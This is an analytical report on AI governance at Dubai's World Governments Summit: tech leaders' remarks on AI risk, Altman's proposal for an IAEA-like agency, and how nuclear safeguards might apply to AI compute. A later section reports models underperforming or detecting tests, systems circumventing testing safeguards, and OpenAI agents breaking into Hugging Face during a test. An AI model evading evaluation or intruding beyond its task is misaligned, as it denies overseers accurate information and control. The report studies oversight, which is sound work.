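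The work in Dubai that fed into the Principles was the OECD group's, not the roundtable's. The group's schedule ended at one o'clock on Saturday, and the 2019 roundtable opened on Sunday morning, too late to change the group's text. Two people involved in the 2018 roundtable could still have brought ideas from it to the OECD group: Hodes, who sat in the group for the UAE, and Nicolas Miailhe, president of The Future Society, who was an invited expert. The OECD committee also had another month to work on its draft.

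The texts do not settle whether the 2018 report influenced the OECD's AI Principles of 2019. The Principles encourage governments to test AI in controlled environments, which resemble the report's sandboxes, but Britain's financial regulator had opened a sandbox in 2016 and the idea was already popular. The Principles do not include Havrda's more distinctive proposals, for a joint AGI project and a deal on its benefits. Under the 2019 version, AI systems were not to pose "unreasonable safety risk", but there was no provision on safely overriding, repairing or shutting down systems that misbehave, which the OECD added in 2024.

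The definition has had a wider influence. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found that most definitions in regulations and standards derive from the OECD's work, including the expert group's paper. The glossary in the UAE's own account of the 2024 roundtable also seems to follow the OECD, since its entry for an AI system reads like a plain-language version of the OECD's 2023 definition. Sun and colleagues also found that the OECD's definitions blurred the line between an AI model and the larger system around it, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible when a law gives different duties to the makers of each.

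The UAE deserves only a little of the credit. It provided the venue and one of the group's members, but Juárez Mojica and a Slovenian researcher led the work on the definition. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists six countries from outside the OECD among the adopters, but not the UAE. The UAE was still not an adherent as of December 2023 (OECD, 2024).

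These records show who came to Dubai and what they proposed, but not whether anyone acted differently as a result. Comparing the drafts from before and after the OECD meeting would show what the experts changed there. For the roundtables, the best evidence would be an official's statement that the discussion led them to adopt or drop a policy.

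## What technology leaders said about AI risk at the summit, 2017 to 2026

The roundtables were held off camera, but heads of technology companies have also spoken on the summit's main stage to thousands of officials and executives, usually in an interview of about half an hour with Al Gergawi or Al Olama. When a company leader describes a danger, the minister can ask in front of other governments what the company intends to do about it, so the hosts' follow-up questions matter almost as much as the answers.

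The guests had different stakes in AI. In 2017 and 2023 Musk spoke mainly as the head of a car company and a rocket company, although he had co-founded OpenAI in 2015. By his 2025 interview he led a frontier lab, xAI. Sundar Pichai's Google owns another, Google DeepMind. Robin Li of Baidu and Joseph Tsai of Alibaba lead Chinese companies that build their own models, usually somewhat behind the frontier. Jensen Huang's Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and Larry Ellison's Oracle sells databases and cloud computing. Chamath Palihapitiya is an investor.

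### Musk in 2017

Musk first spoke at the summit on 13 February 2017. He was in Dubai for Tesla's official launch in the UAE, according to Teslarati's *"A Conversation with Elon Musk" at the World Government Summit 2017*. The World Governments Summit's press release, *Elon Musk warns global governments about the future* (2017), ended with the news that customers could now order two Tesla models online. Dubai Protocol's *Al Gergawi interviews Elon Musk about artificial intelligence* (2017) records that the crown prince and deputy ruler of Dubai came to listen.

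Musk warned about AGI. He told Al Gergawi that he was not worried about narrow systems such as those that drive cars, but that AI "much smarter than the smartest human on Earth" would be "a dangerous situation". He compared the prospect to knowing that super-intelligent aliens would arrive within 20 years at most. The organisers published this account a year later as *Elon Musk* (World Governments Summit, 2018).

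Al Gergawi asked what advice Musk had for the 139 governments at the event. Musk told them to pay close attention to AI and make sure it did not endanger the public, because scientists can become too absorbed in their work to notice its consequences. Newsweek presented this as a call for regulation, but Musk did not call for regulation in the remarks it quoted. Watching AI takes a government little effort, but it only helps if officials know what to look for and how to respond, and Musk did not tell them either.

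Musk also suggested that people might merge with machines. He thought a faster connection between the brain and its "digital extension" could help with the control problem, which is how to keep an AI that is smarter than people under their direction. This is a weak remedy, because a faster connection would let a person give instructions more quickly, but the machine might still not follow them. Musk also had a commercial interest in the idea, since he had founded Neuralink, a brain implant company, the year before.

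Al Gergawi followed up by asking Musk whether aliens would really visit within 20 years. Musk explained that digital super-intelligence would be like an alien, and Al Gergawi pressed him on whether there was life elsewhere. Musk thought it probable. The audience probably enjoyed the friendly exchange, but a question about what governments should watch for would have been more useful to them.

Much of the interview was about other subjects. Musk expected automation to put 12% to 15% of the workforce out of a job over 20 years, and said governments would have to pay everyone a basic income. He thought the harder problem was how people would find meaning without work. He also predicted that within about ten years almost no new cars would need a driver. That period is nearly over and most new cars still need one, which is a reason to be careful with his dates, though AI in general has advanced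 much faster than most people expected in 2017.

### Musk in 2023

Musk returned by video on 15 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The official programme, the World Governments Summit's *A Conversation with Elon Musk 2.0* (2023), lists a 37-minute session with Al Gergawi. Asian Lite's *AI one of biggest risks to civilisation, warns Elon Musk* (2023) reported that he called AI one of the biggest risks to the future of civilisation and said it had great promise and "great danger".

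This time he asked for regulation. He said AI was a bigger risk than cars, planes or medicine, and that governments should regulate it as they regulate those. He accepted that this might slow AI down a little and thought that "could be a good thing", according to The National.

The comparison implies much stricter oversight than monitoring. A company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new aircraft or drug. If governments treated frontier AI the same way, a lab would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. That would require reliable tests, which researchers still lacked in 2023. Musk did not propose a regulator or say which models it should cover.

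In the same interview, Musk warned governments against cooperating too much. Fox Business' *Elon Musk says 'single world government' could lead to end of civilization* (2023) reports that he argued a single world government could end civilisation. He said that when Rome fell, learning continued in the Islamic world because the two societies were separate. Arab News' *Government officials warned over having 'too much of a world'* (2023) quotes him as wanting enough "civilizational diversity" that a failure in one place does not bring down everything.

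This argument works for disasters that stay where they start, but poorly for a dangerous AI system, which could copy itself or cause harm across borders. Strict rules in one country would not protect that country from a careless developer elsewhere. Musk was right that a powerful world authority carries its own dangers, but his two warnings are in tension, and it would have been interesting to hear how he reconciled them.

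Al Gergawi does not seem to have asked. The National reported his question about disinformation on Twitter, which Musk had recently bought, but no follow-up about AI. The talk also covered Musk's search for a new chief executive, the length of a university education, his children's use of social media and, again, aliens. (He now thought that people were probably alone.)

Less than nine months later, Musk's new company, xAI, released its first model to a group of testers, GZERO Media (2023) reported. Musk had recommended slower progress and then added another competitor, though the two can be consistent if someone wants every developer to slow down but chooses to compete while none of them does.

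### Huang in 2024 and the people who "scare"

Huang's interview on 12 February 2024 is easier to check than most, because the transcription company Fireflies published a transcript, *Full Interview*. The software garbled some names, but the meaning is clear.

Al Olama began by asking how many of Nvidia's chips seven trillion dollars would buy, a joke about the sum Altman was reportedly trying to raise. Huang answered, "All the GPUs." Al Olama then asked whether countries that could not afford the chips would fall behind. Huang thought they would not, because computing was becoming so much cheaper. He urged every country to move as fast as it could to build "sovereign AI", meaning AI that it trains on its own data and runs on its own computers.

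About halfway through their conversation, Al Olama mentioned "fear mongering" about AI taking over the world, though he also said that AI had the power to harm people. He argued that governments regulate particular uses of electricity, not electricity itself, and asked Huang to name one use of AI that governments should regulate against.

The way he put the question left out the danger Musk had described. Rules about uses can deal with a biased hiring system or a fake video. But if the danger lies in what a model can do, a lab might lose control of it during training or testing, before any customer uses it.

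Huang said that people must develop and apply AI safely, and that the existing rules for cars, planes and medicine should expand to cover it. He also said that "some interests" wanted to scare people about AI so that others would do nothing and rely on those interests.

News outlets repeated this remark. Reuters's *Nvidia CEO Huang says countries must build sovereign AI infrastructure* (Sterling, 2024) quotes it almost word for word as it appears in the transcript. The organisers' press release, *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (World Governments Summit, 2024), has Huang complaining of "companies that want to scare everyone". That wording comes from an earlier answer, though it resembles a loose version of the same remark. In the earlier answer, he said that companies liked to "mystify" and "terrify" when AI infrastructure was really just computers that anyone could buy.

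Huang therefore made the charge twice, and named nobody either time. He objected to the idea that "only two or three people in the world" should build AI, so he probably meant the leaders of frontier labs. (The press release also says that he wanted to achieve "safety and compatibility". In the transcript he talks about safety and alignment, which is the field's word for making AI pursue the goals people intend. Somebody probably translated the interview into Arabic and back.)

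Huang's suspicion was reasonable, because a lab with a strong model can gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. But a person who profits from a warning may still be right, and Huang's argument has no bearing on whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

Huang also had a commercial interest, because Nvidia would sell far more chips if every country built its own AI infrastructure than if a few labs built AI for everyone. The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports the previous October, and Nvidia had said it was working with customers in the Middle East to get licences for new products, Sterling reported. Huang did not mention this on stage, though he praised Core42, an Abu Dhabi AI company.

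Al Olama did not repeat the question that Huang had avoided. When Huang called the release of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the most important event of the previous year, Al Olama suggested "Or Falcon", the UAE's own open model, and Huang agreed that it was excellent. Al Olama said that the UAE also favoured open source, then asked what kind of chip might come after GPUs. According to the programme in World Governments Summit's *Jensen Huang*, Huang was due at the roundtable whose delegates saw nothing to fear from AI about half an hour after he left the stage. The next day, Altman took a different view and called for an international agency.

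### Li, Pichai and Ellison in 2025

Several company leaders spoke about AI over three days in 2025. The official audience was about 6,000 people in Dubai and 1.5 million online, according to The Circuit's *Baidu's Li tells Dubai summit AI costs pushing China to innovate*.

Baidu's Robin Li told Al Olama that the high cost of AI had pushed Chinese companies to find cheaper methods. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose inexpensive models had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier. "You just don't know when and where innovations come from," he said. Li presented this as good news, and The Circuit did not report him naming any danger or remedy. But his point also suggests a difficulty in controlling frontier AI, because an inspector who watches only the biggest labs could miss a cheap model from an unexpected place. Baidu also had business interests in Dubai, and the next month it agreed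 with the city's transport authority to bring in driverless taxis.

Pichai named deepfakes and misinformation as dangers and asked for global standards on both, according to Economy Middle East's *Google CEO highlights role of AI, quantum breakthroughs in shaping future* (2025). He also told governments to learn to assess AI risks and put safeguards in place, which was the year's most useful suggestion for frontier AI. The 2018 roundtable had proposed government evaluations too, but this time the idea came from the head of a company whose models officials would want to examine. Economy Middle East does not report that he offered them access.

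His other advice was mostly about adoption. He told governments to build infrastructure, train workers, open up public data and write forward-looking rules. He also praised the UAE's plan to train a million people to write instructions for AI. Google sells advertising and cloud services in the UAE, as it does in most countries, so it would gain if governments and companies there used more AI.

In *Elon Musk talks 'tech support' governance as world leaders champion innovation-driven reforms* (2025), the World Governments Summit's organisers quoted Pichai as saying that it was "too early to regulate the technology", by which he meant quantum computing, not AI.

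Ellison appeared by video with Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, rather than with one of the Emirati hosts. He warned that passwords and data were so easy to steal and hold to ransom that countries had to modernise their systems. He also wanted each country to unify its data so that an AI model could use it, as The Circuit's *Musk talks digging tunnels and cutting budgets at Dubai summit* reported.

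Oracle sells databases, cloud computing and security, so Ellison was largely recommending his own company's products. He may still be right about weak security. But a single store of a nation's health, tax and police records would be a very attractive target for thieves, and it would give a government with few checks on its power a detailed picture of each resident. A good follow-up question would have been who would be allowed to see the data.

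The bleakest comment in The Circuit's coverage of the week came from Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, rather than from anyone selling technology. She said that AI could turn into a great story or a nightmare, and that there were "many, many unknowns".

### Musk in 2025

Musk spoke again by video on 13 February 2025, this time with Al Olama. By then he led a frontier AI lab and ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's campaign to cut the American federal government. The session was titled "Boring Cities, AI and DOGE", and the Sri Lankan magazine Business Today described its subjects with government cuts first, then AI and robots, then tunnels.

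When Al Olama asked about the efficiency campaign, Musk said the United States needed to "delete entire agencies", according to The National's *Elon Musk says America should 'mind its own business' rather than meddle* (2025). He complained that in America "everything is illegal". Al Olama also asked about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, and how to stop a later government from undoing the cuts. Musk compared bureaucracy to weeds, which grow back unless someone pulls out the roots.

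Two years before his 2025 interview, Musk had wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate planes and medicine. In the United States, federal agencies regulate both. Musk did not say in the interview that he would abolish those particular agencies, and a person can want fewer regulators in general but a new one for AI. Still, reports of the interview do not mention any request for AI regulation.

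Musk talked about the danger of AI. "AI is like a super genius child," he said. "What values do we teach it?" The quotation comes from an attendee's notes, Page's *8 Leadership Reflections from the "Other Davos"*, which an association of communications executives published. It is consistent with Business Today's account, in which Musk hoped AI would encourage humanity's growth if people raised it correctly. He expected human intelligence to become a small fraction of the total. He also joked that he hoped AI would be kind to humanity, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

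Comparing AI to a child is better than comparing it to aliens in one respect, because people build AI and can influence what it becomes. But the comparison may be too comforting. Parents share much of their nature with their children and don't have to work out from scratch how to make them care about other people, whereas AI developers do.

Musk's example of a badly raised AI was political. AP News' *Elon Musk calls for the US to 'delete entire agencies'* (2025) reported him saying that a system designed for "diversity at all costs" might decide that too many men held power and execute them. The underlying problem is serious, because a capable system that pursues almost any single goal without limit, including profit or winning a war, could do terrible things that its designers never wanted.

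Business Today summarised his remedy as making AI "maximally truth-seeking". He criticised Google's Gemini for producing historically false pictures of America's founders. Honest and accurate AI would be good, but accuracy alone does not make a system safe. A system could understand the world perfectly and still have goals that are bad for people, just as a skilled fraudster often understands the victim very well.

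This remedy also depended on the developer instead of a government, and Musk was selling a product that he said met the standard. He called Grok 3, xAI's next chatbot, "scary smart", which he meant as praise, and promised it within a week or two. *Elon Musk asks US to 'delete all agencies, mind its own business'* (Saseendran, 2025) also reported his forecast that humanoid robots, like the ones Tesla was developing, would produce so much that money might lose its meaning.

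Musk had more business in the UAE by then than in 2017. Before the interview, he signed a draft agreement with the government for the Dubai Loop, a network of tunnels that his Boring Company would dig, according to The Circuit. In a statement, the crown prince described 17 kilometres of tunnel, 11 stations and more than 20,000 passengers an hour, but he said only that the two sides would "explore" the project and gave no price. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund, had invested in Musk's company xAI two months earlier.

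Musk and Al Olama announced the tunnels together on stage, which gave Al Olama one more reason not to press his guest about AI.

### Tsai and Palihapitiya in 2026

On 4 February 2026 Al Olama moderated a panel called "Where Is AI Heading?" with Tsai and Palihapitiya. At the 2025 summit, Tsai had argued that not everyone needs the "smartest child" and that practical uses matter more. Musk used almost the same comparison at that summit, but to raise a question about values.

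The main danger discussed on the 2026 panel was dependence. Palihapitiya said that within three to five years every country would have to decide how far it wanted to control its own productivity. He and Tsai both recommended open-source models, which a government can run on its own computers. Tsai explained that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and earns money from cloud computing, according to the official account by the World Governments Summit (2026). Alibaba has data centres in Dubai, so a government that took his advice might well become a customer.

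Tsai said open models are appealing because once a country has a copy, what it does with the model "will have nothing to do with the original open source model maker" (Dayanand, 2026, *AI is becoming a sovereignty decision for governments, global leaders warn*). This independence helps a health ministry with confidential records. It also protects anyone who misuses a copy, though the accounts of the panel do not mention this.

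The Indian magazine Business Today (2026) reported that Palihapitiya said open source offered "total transparency". That claim is too strong. Anyone can inspect the billions of numbers that make up an open model, but researchers still cannot tell from them why the model gives a particular answer or what it would do in a new situation.

Reports of the panel also differ on the financial risk. In the official account, both men denied that AI was a bubble. Al Qaydi (2026), in *AI hype could cost billions with no return, warns top investor*, reported a warning that hundreds of billions of dollars could earn nothing. Both versions may be fair, because Palihapitiya thought AI might help discover a far better battery or superconductor. Such a discovery would be a triumph for AI but could also destroy the value of the energy projects that companies are now building for it.

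The official account left out his harshest comment, that "agents" had become the latest word used to justify another $200 billion or $300 billion of investment. He was wrong to treat agents as mainly a slogan, since companies now use them for a lot of real work. The Emirati government was not persuaded either, and set up its taskforce on agentic AI the same year.

The next question was about countries that had not yet adopted AI. Palihapitiya said they should stay "one generation behind" the frontier and use existing models to teach children, cure disease and make it easier to renew a driving licence. Tsai said that building everything from chips to models was like building a military industry, and "not for everybody". This is sensible advice for a small country with little money. Following it may even be safer, because other people will have found many of a model's faults by the time the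 country adopts it, though the country can still be harmed by what happens at the frontier.

### How the message changed

| Speaker and year | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2017 | AI smarter than any person | Attention from governments; merging with machines |
| Musk, 2023 | AI as a risk to civilisation | Regulation like that for planes and medicine |
| Huang, 2024 | Relying on others for AI | National infrastructure; wider use of existing rules |
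| Li, 2025 | None reported | None reported |
| Pichai, 2025 | Deepfakes and misinformation | Global standards; officials who can assess AI |
| Ellison, 2025 | Stolen data | Unified data and better security |
| Musk, 2025 | AI with the wrong values | Truth-seeking AI |
| Tsai and Palihapitiya, 2026 | Dependence; wasted investment | Open models on a country's own computers |

Catastrophic risk took up less of these sessions over time, although Musk never spoke only about AI and the exact share is hard to measure. It was one of the main subjects in 2017 and 2023. In 2025, AP News described scattered references to AI's dangers in a talk about the Trump administration, and reports of the 2026 panel do not mention catastrophic risk. AI became much more capable throughout this period, so the reasons for concern had not gone away.

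Proposals for safety became more specific up to 2024 and then less so. Musk called for AI to be watched in 2017 and regulated in 2023, and Altman suggested an international agency in 2024. After that, only Pichai proposed a task for governments that would help with frontier models. Advice about adoption, by contrast, became more detailed. At the 2026 summit, the organisers and the consultancy Bain launched an AI Readiness Tool, which concerns readiness to use AI, according to Fast Company Middle East.

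The meaning of control also changed. In 2017 Musk's control problem was about whether people could control machines. In 2026 Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, told the summit that countries needed some technology fully under their own control, "so that nobody can turn it off", as Business Today's *The World's AI Reckoning at the World Governments Summit* (2026) reported. He was reasonably concerned that a foreign company or government could cut off a country's services. People who worry about advanced AI have nearly the opposite concern, that it may one day be impossible to turn off.

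This change is partly due to who was speaking. Musk gave three of these interviews, and among the other speakers only Altman said much about catastrophic risk. Most of the others sold or financed AI, so they had good reason to talk about buying it. But the organisers choose the guests, and no independent safety researcher shared the stage with a company leader in any of these sessions. To get a different conversation, the organisers could have invited Stuart Russell, who came to the roundtable in 2018.

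### Public positions and private ones

These interviews put company leaders' positions on record. Musk asked for AI regulation in 2023, so anyone can compare his later conduct with that request, and politicians who want to regulate AI can quote him.

The summit remarks are poor evidence of what the speakers believed. In October 2024, at a conference in Riyadh, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%, while xAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $40 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Four months later in Dubai, he reportedly joked about whether AI would be kind. He may have become less worried, or Al Olama may not have asked him for a number. Even a sincere warning, as Musk's may have been, can help a company raise money, because a technology that might end civilisation sounds powerful.

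None of the accounts of these sessions records a speaker promising to delay a model, pay for outside tests or let officials examine a system before its release. The nearest thing to a firm plan was an agreement to explore the Dubai Loop. Dubai's crown prince met Musk again in December 2025, with Al Olama present, according to the Dubai Media Office.

When Musk said in 2025 that he did not want to be "hasty" in releasing Grok 3, he was talking about polishing a product he expected to release within two weeks. Al Olama could have asked which safety tests the model had to pass before release, and what xAI would do if it failed one.

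## Sam Altman's 2024 call for an international AI agency

Sam Altman spoke at the summit by video on 13 February 2024, the day after Huang complained about people who scare others over AI. He told Al Olama that the world would need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems and that the UAE could host a meeting of world leaders to discuss it, and the minister immediately agreed.

### Minister for a day

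The official programme, World Governments Summit's *Sam Altman* (2024), allotted 20 minutes for the conversation. The recording, ET Now's *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?* (2024), has a machine-generated transcript that sometimes attributes one speaker's words to the other, but press reports confirm the relevant passages.

Al Olama brought up the film *Freaky Friday*, in which two people swap bodies, and asked Altman what one regulatory decision he would make if he were the UAE's AI minister for a day. Altman first suggested a regulatory sandbox, then asked to change his answer.

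Altman expected countries to try many kinds of regulation, and approved of that, but thought they would eventually need "some sort of global system" for the most powerful models, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set the audits and safety measures that developers had to complete before deploying a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He said the UAE was well placed to lead the discussions "for a bunch of reasons", which he did not list. If he were minister, he said, he would host a one-day conference with leaders from around the world.

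"Consider it done," Al Olama replied. "We'll do it."

Some reports overstated the offer. Zawya quoted Altman as saying that the UAE could lead in "how to set that up", but in the transcript he spoke only of leading the discussions. Abdulla (2024), in *Dubai*, reported him as inviting experts, while Van Zyl (2024), in *OpenAI's Altman reveals deepest AI fears, hopes to UAE audience*, reported him as inviting leaders, which matches the transcript. The difference matters because experts had already met in Dubai in 2018 and 2019, and only leaders could make commitments for their countries.

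Al Olama then asked whether the United Nations, the G7 and the G20 were on the right track with regulation. Altman, who had proposed a conference himself about a minute earlier, answered that the world was still at the talking stage and that everybody was "having a conference". He said that within a few years governments would have to move to an action plan with real support around the world. When Al Olama asked what exactly that would take, Altman said it was not "for OpenAI to say", although the company had said a good deal about it nine months earlier.

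### "Very subtle societal misalignments"

Near the end, Al Olama asked what kept Altman awake at night, a subject he said "the fearmongers and the opportunists talk about". Altman worried more about "very subtle societal misalignments" than about killer robots, which did not much interest him. In such misalignments, AI systems are at work throughout society and things go horribly wrong without anyone intending harm. Abdulla reported that Altman feared this would happen if governments did not regulate AI, but Altman attached no such condition.

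He gave no example either. He may have meant something like millions of people taking advice from assistants that flatter them, or banks, hospitals and ministries each handing more decisions to AI because it works well, until nobody can easily take the decisions back. In either case, no single product launch would clearly mark when things went wrong.

An agency like the IAEA is poorly suited to that danger. Its inspectors might find out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, but they would learn little about the slow effects of models that had already passed inspection. Detecting those effects would require something closer to public health statistics, collected over years in many countries. Inspectors could still test models before release for some of the traits behind slow harms, such as flattery. Altman described the agency and his fear about five minutes apart, and Al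 Olama did not ask how the two were related.

### Who thought of it first

Altman had been making this argument since the previous spring. On 16 May 2023, he proposed an American or global agency to a US Senate committee, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He also mentioned the IAEA as a precedent there.

Three days later Al Olama called for a global coalition to police AI. The National (2023) reported that he told a conference the world finds out when a country enriches uranium to weapons grade, whether or not the country admits it, and that AI needed "the same level of oversight". He also gave a good reason for a small country to want this: AI that went wrong in China, the United States or Britain would still harm people in the UAE, even if the UAE had the best safeguards on Earth.

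This is very different from his February 2024 question to Huang about which uses of AI to regulate. The two positions can be consistent, since a government can regulate uses at home and want inspectors for the most dangerous systems abroad. But in 2023 he was worried about what other countries might build, which rules about uses in the UAE would not address.

Al Olama explained the idea further in an interview, TIME's *Omar Al Olama*. He wanted a treaty that included everyone, and a body like the UN in which Chinese, American and Emirati scientists would work out "where the frontier is". This body would share knowledge, much like the international panel in the UAE's 2031 strategy. He did not mention a right to enter laboratories, which is the main power an agency like the IAEA would add.

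OpenAI published the fullest version of Altman's proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*, on 22 May 2023. In it, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority over every project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Tracking computing power and electricity use would help it find these projects. It would focus on existential risk and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

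They did not expect this to happen all at once. Companies could start by following the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The three men also wanted the leading projects to coordinate. Governments could merge them into one, rather like Havrda's "CERN for AI", or everyone could agree to cap how much AI improved each year.

The threshold would have been well above anything OpenAI was selling at the time. The three men wanted no licences or audits for existing systems, whose risks they thought were similar to those of other internet technologies. This exemption was convenient for OpenAI, but it was also a sensible way to stop a small inspectorate from spending its time on thousands of harmless products.

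Altman took the proposal to Abu Dhabi on 6 June 2023. He said "We face existential risk" and hoped that "this place can play a real role", according to Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023). An earlier speaker, who ran an AI company belonging to G42, said the Emirati AI industry would be "central to AI regulation globally". G42 is a group tied to the UAE's national security adviser.

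Warner (2023), in *Sam Altman*, wrote that Altman "echoed" Al Olama's idea on this visit. Given the dates, both men more likely picked up a comparison that many people were making that spring. Al Olama still deserves some credit for arguing for international oversight before Altman came to the UAE to ask for it.

### How the IAEA checks a country

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. It carries out most of its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections covering all their nuclear material. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer.

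A country first declares to the agency where its nuclear sites are, how they are laid out and how much uranium and plutonium each holds. It then reports later changes.

The agency then checks the accounts, roughly as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each site and period, the sum is:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

An invented example for a site that stores plutonium:

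| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 |
| Receipts | +120 |
| Shipments | −100 |
| Stock that should be there | 520 |
| Stock that inspectors measure | 511 |
| Unaccounted for | 9 |

The agency judges whether 9 kg is a lot by comparing it with a *significant quantity*, its term for roughly the amount from which a country might make one nuclear bomb, allowing for some waste in the process. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. The site in the example may therefore have lost enough for a bomb, though the gap could also come from measurement errors.

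Measurement errors matter more at large plants. A plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities. A 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and take samples.

Even good accounts don't reveal a site that a country leaves out of them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, so Al Olama was too confident when he said that the world always knows. The agency later wrote an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, and most countries have accepted it.

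The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot force a country to follow its rules. If a country breaks them, the agency's board of 35 member states can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board referred North Korea in 1993, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### What AI companies would declare, and what inspectors would count

AI developers would most naturally declare large training runs, the long computations that produce models. In October 2023 US President Biden ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

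Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 29,000 of these chips running for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts. A company would find it hard to hide such a project from its electricity supplier, so tracking energy use is a reasonable idea.

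But 10²⁶ operations is a much worse threshold than 8 kg of plutonium. The plutonium figure comes from the physics of bombs, which does not change much, while the computing figure was a guess about where danger might begin. Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so an agency would have to lower its threshold regularly and watch more projects each time.

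Accounting is an even bigger problem. A thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium reduces the stock by 8 kg, but one who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the sum above comes to zero.

The best reply is that an agency could count chips instead of models. A chip can be in only one place at a time. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. The agency could register each chip at the factory and check later that it was still in its declared data centre. Running a powerful model for millions of users also takes many chips, so the count would cover use as well as training. It would still miss a stolen model that ran on a few machines.

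### What inspectors could see

Inspectors can use an instrument to identify plutonium by its radiation, but no comparable instrument exists for dangerous models. They would have to test what a model can do, and it might perform worse in a test than in actual use, either because the testers asked the wrong questions or because the model detected that it was being tested.

The risk is no longer just theoretical. In September 2026, a group of national leaders warned in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that capable AI systems had been "circumventing testing safeguards". *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two months before Altman's address to the Council that September, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test.

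Inspectors could start with simpler questions, such as how much computing power a developer used, whether it ran the tests it had promised, and how well it protected its models from theft. These checks would not prove that a model was safe, but they would make it harder for a developer to lie about it. Some of the tools needed do not exist yet. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter calling for ways to verify that a slowdown in AI development was really happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

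Companies would also worry about their secrets, since an inspector who saw how a frontier lab trained its models would learn things worth billions of dollars. The IAEA has some experience with this, because companies that enrich uranium also have commercial secrets, and the agency agrees with them in advance on what inspectors may see. An AI agency could do the same, though its inspectors would find it harder to know what the hidden part contained.

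### Who would have to agree

An AI agency would need the United States and China most of all, because nearly all the frontier labs are in those two countries. The comparison with the IAEA is weakest here, because the nuclear treaty places most of its obligations on countries that don't have the bomb. An AI treaty on the same pattern would send inspectors to countries with no frontier labs and leave the labs themselves largely uninspected.

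The last step, referral to the Security Council, would work badly for the same reason. The United States and China are both permanent members and can veto any resolution against themselves.

Cold War arms control is a better model for this part of the problem. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's bases, although neither trusted the other. Fortune reported that some experts want a similar deal for AI, with checks and limits on both sides. Such a deal would not need the UAE, though the country might host the negotiations.

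Smaller countries may be easier to persuade, as the UAE shows. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory in exchange for access to American nuclear technology. It now has four working reactors. A country that wants advanced chips might similarly accept inspectors in its data centres. But a seller can put this pressure only on its customers, and the largest seller of AI chips is American, so it would not work on the United States.

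An international agency could also take too long to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the treaty behind most of its inspections took effect in 1970. In February 2026, Altman said that early forms of superintelligence could arrive within a couple of years. If he was right, an agency that took as long as the IAEA would come much too late. OpenAI's plan to begin with companies and individual countries partly addressed this problem, because those steps don't require a treaty.

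I think the comparison holds up best as a description of the goal.

Governments would want a threshold for oversight of AI, a right to inspect sites and a body to report to, as they have for plutonium. They would have to get these by different means, starting with chips and an agreement between two rivals.

### Altman's interests in the Gulf

Altman made the remarks while courting Middle Eastern investors for a project to make more AI chips, according to Newman (2024) in *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI*. Circuit's *Sam Altman* named the UAE as one of the investors he was reportedly approaching. OpenAI also had a partnership with G42.

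Al Olama opened the session by returning to the reported $7 trillion, which he had joked about with Huang the day before. He said that he was looking to raise that much himself, and that the news sometimes makes you feel "how audacious people can be", according to *AI poised to change world 'like mobile phones did'* (Combs, 2024). Altman laughed and asked to hear how he managed it. The audience therefore knew about the fundraising, but nobody asked whether it affected Altman's advice.

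AP News' *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make artificial intelligence dangerous* (2024) noted that the conversation did not touch on the UAE's tight control of speech or the spying allegations against G42. Both are relevant to whether the country is a good place to plan the oversight of AI.

OpenAI later received Emirati money when MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that invested in Musk's xAI, joined its October 2024 funding round. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42 announced Stargate UAE, a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. That is 25 times the 40 megawatts in the calculation above, so an international AI agency would have good reason to inspect it.

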